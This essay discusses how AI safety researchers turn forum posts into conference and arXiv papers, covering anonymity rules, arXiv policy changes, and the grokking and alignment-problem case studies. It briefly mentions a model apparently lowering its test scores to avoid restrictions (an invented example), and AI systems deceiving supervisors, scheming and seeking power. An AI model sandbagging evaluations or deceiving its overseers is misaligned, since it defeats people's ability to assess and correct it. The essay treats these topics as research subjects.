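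ICML accepts only papers typeset in LaTeX and automatically rejects any whose main text runs over eight pages. References and appendices can be any length, but reviewers don't have to read the appendices, so the main evidence has to go in the main text. Authors therefore have to cut a long post heavily, even while adding to it.

### An invented passage before and after

This example uses the researcher whose language model scores lower when a high score would bring restrictions. All the details are invented. Her forum post begins:

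> This is a follow-up to my March post. If you tell the model that high scorers get restricted, it plays dumb! Its score on our chemistry questions fell from 71% to 48%, so it clearly knows what's at stake. The code is on my GitHub. Thanks to Priya and everyone who commented last time, and to the Larch Fund for grant 1187.

The same result in her anonymous paper might read:

> We test whether a language model scores lower when a high score would lead to restrictions on its use. The model answers 400 chemistry questions under three conditions: with no memo, with a memo about office parking, and with a memo of equal length announcing that developers will restrict high-scoring models. Mean accuracy over five runs is 71% with no memo, 70% with the parking memo and 48% with the restriction memo, so extra text alone does not explain the drop. We do not establish whether the model lowers its score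 deliberately. The supplementary material contains the code and all prompts.

The researcher has removed the acknowledgements and all mention of the earlier post, the GitHub account and the grant from the paper. The parking memo is a baseline, so if she didn't test it for the post, she has to run the experiment again. She has also dropped the claim that the model "clearly knows what's at stake", because a lower score cannot show that. She has kept the figures of 71% and 48% because she can't change her results to make the post harder to find.

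### The grokking analysis

Neel Nanda's work on grokking went through a similar conversion, during which arXiv rejected it twice. In grokking, a neural network memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, suddenly learns the general rule. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda and Lieberum (2022) examined a small network that had learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. They posted the analysis on the Alignment Forum on 15 August 2022.

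They found that the network treats numbers as angles. If the clock has p hours, it represents the number a by angles of the form 2πka/p, where k is a whole number. It then adds two angles using identities such as

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

A full turn brings an angle back to its starting point, just as the hours on a clock start again after 12, so adding angles gives the right answer.

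The post was informal. It linked to a code notebook and a Twitter thread, listed ideas for future research and mentioned that Nanda wanted to hire an assistant. It was also far too long to fit in eight pages, with a reading time of 43 minutes.

Nanda printed the post to a PDF and submitted it to arXiv. The moderators rejected it as a "Blog post", a type of content they don't accept. He also paid someone about $200 to convert it to LaTeX, but the moderators rejected that version too, without giving a reason. Other researchers had blamed the formatting, and one had heard that an arXiv moderator liked the content. The second rejection suggests that formatting wasn't the only problem.

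The work reached arXiv on 12 January 2023, 150 days after the post, under a new title, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). The paper had five authors, and ICLR accepted it that year, ranking it in the top 25% of papers. On its OpenReview form, the authors had to certify that the submission contained no acknowledgements and no web address that could identify them.

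The emphasis also changed. Nanda and Lieberum's main claim in the post was that grokking is closely related to phase changes, which are sudden improvements during training. The paper focused instead on progress measures, which the post had included as supporting evidence. These are quantities that reveal gradual learning before the network's performance suddenly improves.

Nanda later discussed both versions in a comment on *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*. He found academic conventions tedious, but thought that submitting to ICLR had made the writing, ideas and experiments much better. He gave most of the credit to his co-author Lawrence Chan, who did almost all the work of meeting those conventions. He regretted that some of the more interesting speculation had ended up in an appendix.

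### How many hours does conversion take?

Nanda described the two rejections in a 2022 LessWrong discussion of a proposal that researchers put more of their forum posts on arXiv. The proposal's author argued that an arXiv version is easier to cite, appears in Google Scholar and reaches machine learning researchers who don't read the forums. The author thought that most posts should not go on arXiv, but that a suitable one could sometimes be prepared in under an hour.

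Several commenters supported the aim. One, who had prepared research summaries for companies and governments, had almost always left out anything that academic search tools did not index. Another thought an arXiv paper would help readers judge the work on its merits, without associating it with a community they might find odd.

The main objection was that arXiv is harder to get into than the proposal implied. One commenter suggested that a post that took less than 300 hours of work probably doesn't belong there, and warned against annoying the moderators with automatic conversions. Another complained that arXiv was hostile to independent researchers without a PhD. A third had submitted papers without an affiliation and never had trouble. The grokking paper listed Nanda as an independent researcher.

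The discussion also produced some estimates of the work involved.

| Work | Original | Conversion for arXiv |
|---|---|---|
| Paper on why people work on agent foundations, a theoretical branch of AI safety | Under 20 hours of writing | 89 hours logged by one author, plus 20 to 60 by another |
| Classification of the ways a measure fails once people optimise for it (Goodhart's law) | Well under 300 hours | About 100 hours, shared by several people |
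| Report on a large project modelling AI risk | 1,000 to 3,000 hours, including the final report | A few dozen hours of paid editing |

The estimate of under an hour therefore looks far too low for most posts. The agent foundations paper took between 109 and 149 hours to convert, at least five times as long as the original took to write. The 300-hour rule is also too strict, since writing and converting this paper took well under 300 hours in total, although the author had done much of the thinking during another project.

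One of its authors thought the extra text, figures and citations had substantially improved the paper, but that adopting a scholarly style and struggling with LaTeX had not. Language models can now do most of that formatting, so a conversion should take less time than it did in 2022, though they save less time on new experiments. None of these three conversions was for NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML, where authors may also have to add baselines and answer reviewers.

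### What arXiv accepts now

arXiv's moderators are volunteers who check whether a submission is a suitable piece of research. They do not peer review it and cannot give authors feedback. They expect properly prepared sections, figures and references, and a reasonably neutral tone. In *Policies for specific content types*, arXiv lists opinion pieces, proposals for future research and very short work among the things it typically doesn't accept. Many forum posts fall into one of these groups.

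arXiv changed its rules for computer science on 31 October 2025. *Attention Authors* (2025), its announcement, requires review articles (surveys of existing research) and position papers (arguments for a view) to pass peer review and be accepted by a journal or conference before submission to arXiv. The Decoder reported that authors must provide proof of acceptance and that submissions without it will probably be rejected. The change does not affect ordinary research papers.

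arXiv blamed language models, which have made review articles easy to produce. It was receiving hundreds of them a month, according to 404 Media. Previously, moderators had accepted a few that were of academic interest and came from researchers they knew.

Researchers disagreed about the change. In *Pre-prints without peer review*, the forum user root collected reactions from X. One researcher thought acceptance at a workshop should be enough, and another suggested a separate category for position papers and reviews that had not been peer reviewed. A supporter of the change complained that people had been posting "random blog posts using paper templates". If moderators share that view, formatting a post in LaTeX will not be enough to get it accepted.

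Since January 2026, anyone submitting to arXiv for the first time has needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. The advice in the 2022 discussion that an academic email address would often be enough is now out of date. A team can avoid this requirement if a member who already has papers in the same section of arXiv submits for everyone.

arXiv also limited everyone to two new submissions per calendar month from 1 October 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, described the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its procedures. Submissions had nearly doubled in two years, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. The limit did not immediately reverse the trend, since arXiv received 42,000 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

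Rejected submissions count towards the limit, but papers submitted by a co-author do not, according to a summary by theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon. Two failed attempts like Nanda's would use up a researcher's allowance for the month.

Authors who use a language model to convert a post also need to check every line. In May 2026, arXiv clarified that it would suspend authors for a year if a paper clearly showed they had not checked a model's output (reported by 404 Media). Such evidence includes references to papers that don't exist and leftover instructions from the model, such as a reminder to fill in the real numbers (CERN Courier, 2026). The risk of these errors is greatest in the related work section, because forum posts often lack one and a model can easily invent it.

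### A conceptual post that reached ICLR

Richard Ngo's introduction to the alignment problem was an argument rather than an experiment, so turning it into a paper raised different problems. Ngo, then at OpenAI, posted it on LessWrong on 10 August 2022. He argued that companies could train very capable AI systems that deceive their supervisors and seek power.

*The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (Ngo, 2022) went from forum post to arXiv report within weeks, with few changes. Ngo kept the first person and most of the wording, but added a formal abstract and a table of contents. He also toned down the style in places, for example by changing "perform astonishingly well" to "perform very capably" in a description of neural networks.

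The ICLR version of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) was a much more thorough rewrite. It replaced the original's three phases of training with three problems that could arise from current methods, moved the research directions to an appendix, and supported its claims with extensive endnotes. It also explained why researchers should sometimes analyse risks that nobody has yet observed clearly, and noted that it mainly offered conceptual analysis, as is typical of ICLR position papers.

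Ngo and colleagues also added a small experiment. They gave a version of GPT-4 questions that other researchers had written to test whether language models know facts about themselves, such as how they were built and trained. The earlier researchers had obtained inconclusive results, whereas this model answered 85% correctly. The experiment supports only one step of the argument, but it gave readers a concrete result to check.

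Citing oneself in the third person can also be odd. In this paper, Ngo and colleagues criticised earlier writing on the subject for being very informal and engaging little with the deep learning literature, and one of their two examples was Ngo's own earlier work, cited as "Ngo, 2020".

If moderators had classed the 2022 report as a position paper under arXiv's current rule, Ngo would have had to wait for a journal or conference to accept it before posting it on arXiv. ICLR announced its 2024 decisions that January, about 17 months after the original post. Moving the report to Computers and Society, the arXiv section one commenter recommended for conceptual work, would not have avoided this requirement, because that section is also part of computer science.

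NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML allow preprints that name their authors during review, but arXiv no longer accepts computer science position papers that are still under review. Authors can still publish them on a forum or in another repository. For example, one author put a PDF of a long series of posts on brain-like AI on OSF, a site for sharing research, after arXiv rejected it.

### Do a new title and new wording hide the post?

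A new title and abstract make it less likely that a reviewer will recognise a post by accident, but a reviewer who searches for the post can still find it. Nanda and colleagues changed their title, but both versions contain "grokking" and "mechanistic interpretability". Searching for those words with "modular addition" could easily lead to the post. Ngo and colleagues kept the same title, so anyone who searched for it could find a signed copy. Ngo had also discussed the 2022 report in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a popular podcast, well before ICLR reviewed the later version.

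ICLR's published reviews don't reliably show how many reviewers recognised either paper, because a reviewer who had read the public version would have had good reason not to mention it.

Rewording is even less effective against a language model with web search, which can search for the same idea in different words. In the invented example, a reviewer could ask it whether anyone had tested a model on chemistry questions after warning that model about restrictions. The post would match, whatever its title, and the figures of 71% and 48% would confirm the match. The author could prevent this only by changing the work itself. Even if she deleted the post, a language model might still identify her from the paper's text.

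Changing the title takes little effort, so it is still worth doing, though it is fairly unusual, at least by the time of publication. root cites a 2023 study of computer science preprints on arXiv, which found that about 66% were eventually published under the same title and 11% under a different one, so roughly one in seven of the published papers had changed title.

Rewriting can also cause problems for readers, who may not realise that the two versions report the same work and could mistake them for independent confirmation of a result. Anyone who finds only the paper will also miss the comments on the post. Under the grokking post, for example, a reader argued that the sudden improvement was a side effect of the training algorithm, then withdrew the argument in January 2023 after finding a mistake in it. Someone who has the same idea after reading the paper could save time by reading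 that exchange.

Keeping the same title can cause confusion too. A reference to "The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective" could mean Ngo's 2022 report or the 2024 paper, which differ in authors, structure and evidence. A citation needs to include the year, and readers should check which version the writer used.

Authors can fix most of this after the decision by linking the two versions and listing what changed. Nanda's post now has a note at the top that a significantly updated version is on arXiv and appeared at ICLR. If the earlier version is also on arXiv, they should upload the new one as a replacement, because moderators may ask them to combine separate submissions of the same work. Readers can then find every version in one place, even if the title has changed.

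## What have safety researchers disputed about posting and peer review?

Safety researchers disagree about whether conference papers are worth writing, whether review can be blind in a field where many people know each other, and who gets credit for a result that first appeared on a forum. They have argued much less about the conferences' rules on public posts. A web search found no documented case of a conference rejecting a paper because its authors had posted the result on a forum.

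### Are conference papers worth the time?

The best-known argument began in 2023, when David Krueger, an AI professor now at the University of Montreal, published a LessWrong post called "Publish or Perish". He had been urging safety researchers outside universities to write up their work for machine learning venues. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article about the field's separation from academia, lists the excuses they gave him: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. Krueger concluded that funders should pay only for work that outsiders can read and use.

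Krueger's main argument was that someone the authors have never met may have the expertise their project needs, but won't find the work or take it seriously. In replies collected in *All of David Scott Krueger (formerly: capybaralet)'s Comments + Replies*, he added that academics have good reasons to ignore work that falls short of their standards of rigour and presentation.

One commenter had shown forum articles to people working in machine learning. Some had never heard of the author and assumed the author was unknown for a reason. Others could not connect the argument to mathematics or code well enough to say whether it was wrong. Another commenter, who had moved from academia into mainstream machine learning research, disliked how often papers are written to impress reviewers, but found research on LessWrong even harder to understand.

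David Manheim, who writes for both journals and forums, was more worried about duplicated work. In *All of Davidmanheim's Comments + Replies*, he argued that researchers can easily believe they are making progress when a peer reviewer would quickly point out that someone else had already done it. He also thought that many forum authors had never written a peer-reviewed paper and so could not judge whether it was worth the effort. He advised everyone to write at least one.

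The most detailed objection came from an alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience and had published no peer-reviewed alignment papers in two years of full-time work. (The description fits Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain's algorithms.) The commenter separated three activities: figuring things out, explaining them to other safety researchers, and explaining them to the machine learning community. The commenter argued that, for some people and projects, getting a paper into a conference would cut the first two by half or more. If so, the paper would have to at least double the value of the remaining work to be worthwhile.

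The commenter also feared that conferences would change what people study. Academics often complain that their colleagues chase fashionable subjects, exaggerate how original their results are and split them into too many papers. A safety researcher who needs papers accepted might drop an important question because it would not make a good conference paper.

Researchers who leave academia for forums still face bad incentives, but different ones. In another discussion, a commenter observed that a fast-growing field without agreed standards rewards people for announcing new research directions, inventing terms and winning the approval of insiders.

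Manheim replied to the argument about time by saying that he and his opponent were counting different things. Most of the benefit of publication goes to other people. Suppose writing a paper takes time and effort worth c to its author, and the paper benefits the author by b and everyone else by B. A self-interested author writes it only if b > c, but the field gains whenever b + B > c, so authors will write fewer papers than would be best for the field.

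The inequality is right, but it doesn't settle the argument, because other people also bear much of the burden. If the author would otherwise have spent those weeks on alignment research, the field loses that research. Adding this loss, C, changes the condition to b + B > c + C. The two sides disagreed mostly about the sizes of B and C, and neither had measured them.

The neuroscience researcher also thought there were easier ways to reach outsiders. A blog post without safety jargon takes far less time to write than a paper, and contacting people directly can work better than either. The researcher had emailed neuroscientists about their work, and some replied that only their collaborators and referees seemed to have read the paper so closely before. Manheim accepted this but called it very unusual. The researcher also had a PhD, and early-career researchers without one may struggle to be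 taken seriously unless they have a publication record.

Many people on both sides liked arXiv as a compromise because it gives work a citable form without the wait for reviewers. Posting there was easier in 2023, before arXiv tightened its rules.

### Are forum comments better than reviews?

Some forum authors think public discussion of their posts already works better than peer review. A commenter who had recently moved from neuroscience to LessWrong called waiting for reviews an "insane slowdown". The commenter argued that experts discuss journal articles in private but discuss posts in public, where everyone can learn from the exchange.

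Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety non-profit Apollo Research, made a similar complaint to Transformer. He said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Adam Gleave, founder of the safety organisation FAR.AI, said that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it begins.

Posting has the advantage of speed, but conference review guarantees that someone will read the paper. An obscure post may get no comments, and its author cannot tell whether readers found no mistakes or never looked. Neel Nanda's projects benefited from both systems. Comments quickly improved the refusal post, and Nanda thought preparing the grokking analysis for ICLR had improved it too.

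People who expect powerful AI soon have drawn opposite conclusions about publishing. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects a takeoff within two years may feel there is no time to write. Daniel Kokotajlo, replying to Manheim, argued that the plan had always been to do the research first and tell the world when the time was right. He thought more people on LessWrong should now try to publish their work because time had run out.

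The case for a conference paper seems strongest when the result is an experiment that a machine learning reviewer can check and its authors have few other credentials. It is much weaker for a speculative argument, or for a warning about a model that its developer will soon replace. Looking back on Krueger's post, Davidmanheim saw significant movement towards academic publishing over the previous two years but still called its message neglected.

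### Do informal write-ups protect researchers from competition?

Krueger also suggested, in what he called a cynical view, that a researcher who doesn't publish can build a "moat", because anyone who wants to work on the subject has to talk to them. He said such a researcher also avoids the risk that someone more skilled will find the flaws in their work or overtake them.

A commenter replied that anyone can read a public post by following a link, without having to talk to its author. The commenter thought that if there is a moat, it is around academic journals, because of their subscription fees and cryptic prose. That is a fair criticism of many journals, but NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML put their accepted papers online for free.

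Kokotajlo thought the stated reasons were the real ones. He found two explanations much more plausible than a moat. Either academic papers aren't worth the effort, or they are, and people exaggerate the effort because formatting a paper and answering reviewers is boring and frustrating. He added that authors who post only on LessWrong are more vulnerable to having their ideas taken and will receive fewer citations.

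Krueger answered that people's behaviour creates a moat, though he was not necessarily accusing them of wanting one, even subconsciously. He said more competition would push them to write more clearly. He added that much safety work never becomes public, and what does is often a Google document of about 100 pages.

The charge is convincing for private documents but weak for most public posts. It partly applies to a public post full of undefined terms, because anyone can open the post but few outsiders can use it. Rewriting it in plain language would help outsiders even if the author never submits it to a conference.

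Other commenters doubted Krueger's proposed funding rule more than his account of the problem. One noted that thousands of academics already depend on funding that requires readable output, and asked what another dozen would add. Krueger replied that funders were not paying those academics to produce the right kinds of output. The neuroscience researcher objected that a funding rule would treat nearly everyone as making the same mistake, when the right choice depends on the project.

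### Is review really blind in a small field?

In a separate forum discussion about improving peer review, a participant suggested publishing cumulative ratings of reviewers while keeping individual reviews anonymous, and said this would preserve double-blind review. Another commenter replied that review is "almost always only single-blind", meaning that reviewers usually know who the authors are but authors don't know who the reviewers are. The first participant conceded the point.

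They probably conceded too much. Someone else in the same discussion recommended the work of Nihar Shah, whose figures suggest the opposite. At ITCS 2023, where authors could post freely, program committee members said in two-thirds of their reviews that they had no idea who wrote the paper. At ICML 2021, reviewers had already seen only about one in twelve of the arXiv papers assigned to them. So the comment is wrong about machine learning conferences in general.

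It could still be right about some parts of AI safety. Many people in the field live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. According to Transformer, it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or partners in the same office or at a leading AI company. A reviewer from that circle may have heard about a project socially months before any post appeared, and keeping the result off LessWrong would not prevent that.

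These friendships also weaken conflict-of-interest checks. OpenReview profiles help organisers spot colleagues and recent co-authors, but not people who share a house or used to date. A reviewer can therefore receive a close friend's paper, recognise it and be the only person who knows there is a conflict. The reviewer can resolve this by telling the area chair in confidence.

Many safety papers will go to reviewers outside this circle, so the commenter's claim is most plausible when the conference finds specialist reviewers for a paper on a narrow subject. Matching reviewers to papers more closely makes the reviews more expert but weakens anonymity.

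### Do known forum authors gain or lose by being recognised?

A reviewer who admires an author's forum posts may give the paper the benefit of the doubt, and may understand it better from having followed the earlier discussion. But many established researchers have a low opinion of the forums, so recognizing a paper from a forum can also lead a reviewer to judge it more harshly.

Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academics used to view people who worried about existential risk from AI with the kind of suspicion one has of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". The same article quotes a forum comment by Krueger, who said some claims popular on LessWrong lead more established researchers to place its users at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know least and are most confident.

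After ICML rejected an early version of Richard Ngo's paper on the alignment problem, an openly hostile thread titled *Richard Ngo submits rationalist mythology as ICML conference paper* appeared on a forum that mocks the rationalist community. The thread linked the paper to his original LessWrong post. Nothing suggests that anyone in the thread reviewed the paper, but a reviewer who shared that contempt and found the LessWrong post could easily have held the paper's origin against him.

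A simple calculation shows when recognition would help. Suppose a share s of the reviewers who recognise an author are sympathetic and raise their scores by g points, while the rest lower theirs by l points. The average change is

s × g − (1 − s) × l,

which is positive only if s is greater than l/(g + l). If sympathetic reviewers add half a point and hostile ones subtract a whole point, at least two-thirds of those who recognise the author have to be sympathetic for the author to break even.

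These numbers are invented, but how a reviewer recognises the author probably matters. A reviewer who remembers a post from months ago is likely to read LessWrong regularly and to be fairly sympathetic, while one who finds it through a web search during review may not be. An author well known on the forums may therefore benefit when reviewers happen to recognise the work and lose out when they search for it.

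In the ACL data, reviewers who recognised authors gave higher scores only when those authors came from the institutions that publish most. An independent researcher with thousands of LessWrong readers may therefore gain no comparable advantage from being recognised.

Double-blind review is more useful to forum authors than many of them seem to think. The machine learning researchers who dismissed forum articles because they had never heard of the author would have had to find a reason in the paper itself if the submission had been anonymous. An author who expects this prejudice has more reason than most to change the title or to post only after the reviews are in.

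### Who gets the credit when a result starts on a forum?

Later papers do cite forum posts, even pseudonymous ones. In 2020, a LessWrong user called nostalgebraist described the "logit lens", a way to see what a language model would predict if it stopped partway through its computation. It takes the model's internal state at an intermediate layer and applies the step that normally turns the final layer's state into a prediction. A 2023 paper presented its method, the "tuned lens", as a refinement of the logit lens and cited nostalgebraist by username.

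Another example is research on sparse autoencoders, small neural networks trained to break a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted an interim report about them on the Alignment Forum in December 2022. An ICLR 2024 paper that applied the method to language models cited the report. Sharkey was an author of both, so the anonymous submission could cite the report only in the third person.

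In May 2023, Alex Turner and colleagues posted on LessWrong about activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen set of numbers to its internal state as it runs. They put a paper on arXiv about three months later. Later papers on steering have generally cited the arXiv version, which still gives the team credit.

Nobody appears to have made a formal complaint about the citations in these three cases. A commenter did object informally that the steering post itself needed a fuller account of related work, because other researchers had already published papers on steering models in similar ways.

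These results are famous, so they are a poor guide to what usually happens. If a later paper takes an idea from a little-known post without citing it, probably only the post's author will notice. Conference rules on prior work offer limited help, because conferences don't always expect authors to discuss forum posts. Knowingly copying a post is still plagiarism, but an author who didn't know about the post may have broken no rule.

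A dated post helps show who had a result first, but Kokotajlo was probably right that authors who publish only on LessWrong receive fewer citations. An EA Forum commenter made the related point that literature reviews usually leave out unpublished work, so they can omit even a post that specialists know well.

David Manheim's experience suggests that turning a forum post into a paper helps it gain exposure. Scott Garrabrant wrote a post classifying the ways a measure can fail once people optimise for it. Manheim pushed to turn the post into a paper and wrote it with him. By Manheim's count in 2022, the paper had received 7 citations in its first year and another 50 after that. He was confident the exposure had justified the effort, although there is no way to know how many citations the post alone would have received.

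Turning a post into a paper can also change what people are citing. Manheim later had to explain that he meant the paper's definition of one kind of failure, not the LessWrong post's.

### Do safety researchers ignore earlier academic work?

Academics have the opposite complaint about credit, that forum authors overlook their work. Researchers in natural language processing told the publication Transformer that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their answers, don't engage meaningfully with mainstream venues. They said the newcomers therefore tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods.

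Krueger came across an example himself. He noted in a forum comment, with a winking face, that the activation function under discussion (a simple formula that a neural network applies at each step) had appeared in one of his own papers ten years earlier. The exchange was good-natured, but a conference reviewer who noticed this might have questioned the newer paper's novelty.

Commenters on Krueger's 2023 post gave similar accounts. One outsider complained that forum authors were discussing language models as complex dynamical systems as though the idea were new. Another, mikbp, sympathised with the community's aims but was extremely frustrated by how "siloed" it was, and urged its members to stop spending time on things others had already done.

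Dan H, who works on AI safety himself, wrote on the EA Forum that the Bay Area effective altruism community working on AI risk was too uniform and too deferential, and that it had historically preferred armchair analysis of deep learning to letting experiments guide its decisions. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and many AI safety funders belong to it. He had been dissatisfied since starting his PhD at Berkeley, and hoped that AI safety would outgrow the movement.

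Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, thought the forums also undervalued academic work on safety. In *All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies*, he defended a colleague whose doctoral research dealt with how models behave on unfamiliar data. He wrote that some LessWrong readers might not value that research, but that it was inaccurate to say it was not safety work.

A more serious charge is that insularity leads to false conclusions. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who compared studies of AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language. They argued that a small, overlapping set of authors who all expect very powerful AI soon may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. They took the risk seriously and wanted stronger evidence for it.

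Transformer's criticism is more credible in one respect, because the article criticised an ecosystem that Transformer's own main funder, Coefficient Giving, largely pays for. Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. But the article relied on interviews and chosen examples, and it didn't measure how often safety researchers miss earlier work compared with other people in machine learning.

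One commenter who supported Krueger said the whole machine learning community was also bad at comparing its results with previous research. Forum authors may be worse, since nobody requires them to include a related work section. But a reader can point out a missing reference within hours, and the author can add it immediately.

Peer review doesn't fully solve the problem either. If ICML sends a safety paper to three reviewers from the same small community, they may share its blind spots. Outsiders are the most likely to notice a forgotten paper from another field, but they are also the least likely to know the forum literature. A mixed panel would be better than one with only insiders or only outsiders.

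An EA Forum commenter suggested an experiment that could settle some of this dispute, in which readers would judge the same content presented as either a preprint or a forum post. If machine learning researchers rated the preprint much higher, that would support Krueger's claim that presentation keeps good work from reaching them. If they rated the two about equally, forum authors could concentrate on finding readers instead of worrying about format.

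### Has a conference ever rejected a paper because of a forum post?

A web search found no desk rejection or formal complaint at NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML caused by a forum post. All three conferences allow signed public versions, so such a rejection should be rare. It would most likely happen because the submitted paper linked to the post or the post named ICML during review.

The closest lead is ICML's rejection of Ngo's paper, which he discussed on Twitter. But even the hostile thread that drew attention to the rejection contains no evidence that the post caused it. The paper was conceptual and had few experiments, so ICML, which mostly publishes technical results, could easily have rejected it on its merits. ICLR accepted a heavily rewritten version the following year.

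The lack of cases is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the conferences keep most of the relevant decisions confidential. ICLR gave only a total for its 2026 desk rejections, which could include a few for links to LessWrong.

Authors have little reason to reveal such a case. They would have to admit breaking an anonymity rule, and they might want to submit the same paper elsewhere within weeks. They might also never learn that a reviewer marked their paper down because of a post, since the reviewer would probably write only that the contribution was small or the argument unconvincing.

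Conferences sometimes publicise rejections to explain a crackdown. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) describes desk rejections of papers because an author who was also a reviewer had used a language model after being assigned to a policy that prohibited it. The organisers first gave the number as 497 papers and later corrected their account. They put the chance of having wrongly flagged even one review at 0.0001. If forum posts had led to rejections on a similar scale, ICML would probably have had to explain those too.

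If each rejection independently had a 5% chance of becoming public, which is a guess, the chance of hearing about none of n rejections would be 0.95ⁿ. That is 60% for 10 rejections and 0.6% for 100. On that assumption, the lack of public reports makes hundreds of rejections very unlikely but is almost no evidence about whether there have been a few.

ICLR would be the best place to look for those few, because it keeps rejected submissions online with their authors' names. A researcher could match these submissions with forum posts and check whether any desk rejection mentioned a link or a version that named the authors. This search would miss papers that reviewers marked down because they disliked the forum, unless a reviewer said so.

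## Would other review arrangements suit forum results better?

Other venues would suit some forum results better. For a new experiment, the best alternative is probably *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), an established journal that takes papers all year. The Alignment Journal, which opened to all authors in October 2026, suits theoretical work but shows reviewers the authors' names. ICLR's blog post track and the proceedings of ILIAD, a conference on the theory of AI alignment, accept some work that would struggle to get into a main conference, but employers probably give these publications less weight. Reviews on the Alignment Forum don't lead to a formal publication.

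| Venue | Are authors hidden from reviewers? | May the work already be public? | How fast is it? | Does it count as a publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMLR | Yes | Yes | No deadlines to wait for | Yes, and some papers are also presented at the main conferences |
| Alignment Journal | No | A signed preprint is normally compulsory | Goal of about a month, with no figures yet | Yes, but the journal is new |
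| ICLR blog post track, 2026 | Only if reviewers don't look at the submission history | No stated rule | 76 days from deadline to decision | Partly, as a reviewed post on an ICLR site |
| ILIAD proceedings, 2025 | Partly | Yes, submissions are public | Two months from deadline to conference | Yes, in a small and little-known series |
| Alignment Forum reviews | No | Yes | From weeks to more than a year | No |

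### How the Alignment Journal works

Two managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, lead the project, and eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions. A pooled donor fund for AI safety paid for the first year. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that the journal had begun by inviting selected authors and then opened to everyone on 22 October.

The founders think existing venues waste experts' time. In their view, conferences rush their reviewers and give them little reason to do well, while forums rarely provide deep expert review except for the most popular work. Their main remedy is to pay reviewers. In April 2026 the Alignment Journal published a possible pay scale, which works out as

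pay = m(100 + 20p) + 100w + 300a dollars.

Here p is the number of pages without appendices, m is 2 for an excellent review and 1 otherwise, w is the number of weeks the review arrives before a four-week deadline, and a is 1 if the reviewer writes a public summary of the paper and 0 if not. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early without a summary, would earn $600. An excellent one, delivered two weeks early with a summary, would earn $1,500.

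The public summary (which the founders first called a "reviewer abstract" and now call a "review summary") appears beside the authors' abstract. It describes what the paper adds to earlier work, its weaknesses and who would benefit from reading it. Authors can ask for changes, and can withdraw the paper if they can't agree on the wording. The summary could help authors whose result is useful but not very new. A conference reviewer who thinks a result adds little to a forum post may recommend rejection, while a reviewer here can recommend the paper and explain in the summary how little it adds.

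The founders aim to publish papers about a month after submission, though they warned that the journal would be slower at first. A month would be far quicker than the 141 days that NeurIPS authors waited in 2026. The goal looks hard to meet with a four-week reviewing deadline, because authors also need time to reply and someone has to write the summary. The founders have promised to publish turnaround times but have none to report yet. When the journal opened to everyone, its home page listed four papers under review and none published. It had filled three of the nine reviewer places for those papers.

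### What authors lose when reviewers see their names

Under the Alignment Journal's April plan, reviewers know who the authors are because, according to a footnote, hiding names "seems hopeless in the age of preprints and LLM-assisted author inference". That is too pessimistic for conferences in general, where most reviewers don't seem to recognise the authors, but it is more plausible for a specialist journal in a small field. Even there, a reviewer who could look up a name may not bother to, so hiding names could still help unknown authors, who lose that benefit under the journal's plan.

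The journal offers some accountability in return. Reviewers are anonymous during the review, but the journal publishes their names by default if it accepts the paper. A reviewer who approves a famous friend's weak paper will therefore usually be named alongside it. Reviewers of rejected papers stay anonymous, so someone who unfairly rejects a stranger's paper won't be named, a gap the founders acknowledge. The rejected author can publish the review conversation, which may expose a careless argument without identifying the reviewer.

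Rejection is also more visible than at NeurIPS or ICML. The journal lists papers publicly once they pass an initial check, so researchers can volunteer to review them. If a paper leaves the list and never appears in the journal, readers can infer that the editors rejected it or the authors withdrew it.

### Would the Alignment Journal take a forum post?

The Alignment Journal allows papers that have already appeared as forum posts, but it also requires a signed version on a preprint server (arXiv, SSRN, ECCC, PhilPapers or PsyArXiv). An author who has only posted under a pseudonym would presumably have to give a real name. An author whose write-up arXiv has rejected as a blog post would have to improve it or find another server on the list.

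The journal makes an exception for types of paper that the appropriate server doesn't allow. This matters for review articles and position papers, which arXiv's computer science section now accepts only after peer review. Without the exception, the journal wouldn't review these papers until they were on arXiv, where they couldn't be posted without peer review. One of the four papers under review in October was a survey of the limits of methods for controlling superintelligent AI, so the editors are willing to consider this kind of work. Nobody yet knows whether arXiv will treat acceptance by such a new journal as sufficient.

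The scope is a bigger obstacle for most forum results. A submission has to make a claim that would still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. The researcher whose model scored lower on chemistry questions would probably get a desk rejection, because the editors decline tests of what models can or tend to do unless the tests come with a theoretical or conceptual advance. The refusal-direction paper might have had trouble too, since the editors turn away interpretability results that report findings in a model without a formal claim about what such findings can establish.

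Conceptual posts have better prospects. The editors welcome theorems, failed attempts at formalisation and arguments "precise enough to be wrong". A post like Garrabrant's classification of the ways a measure can fail could fit. The journal also doesn't require strict novelty, so a reviewer has less reason to mark a paper down because its main idea has been on LessWrong for a year.

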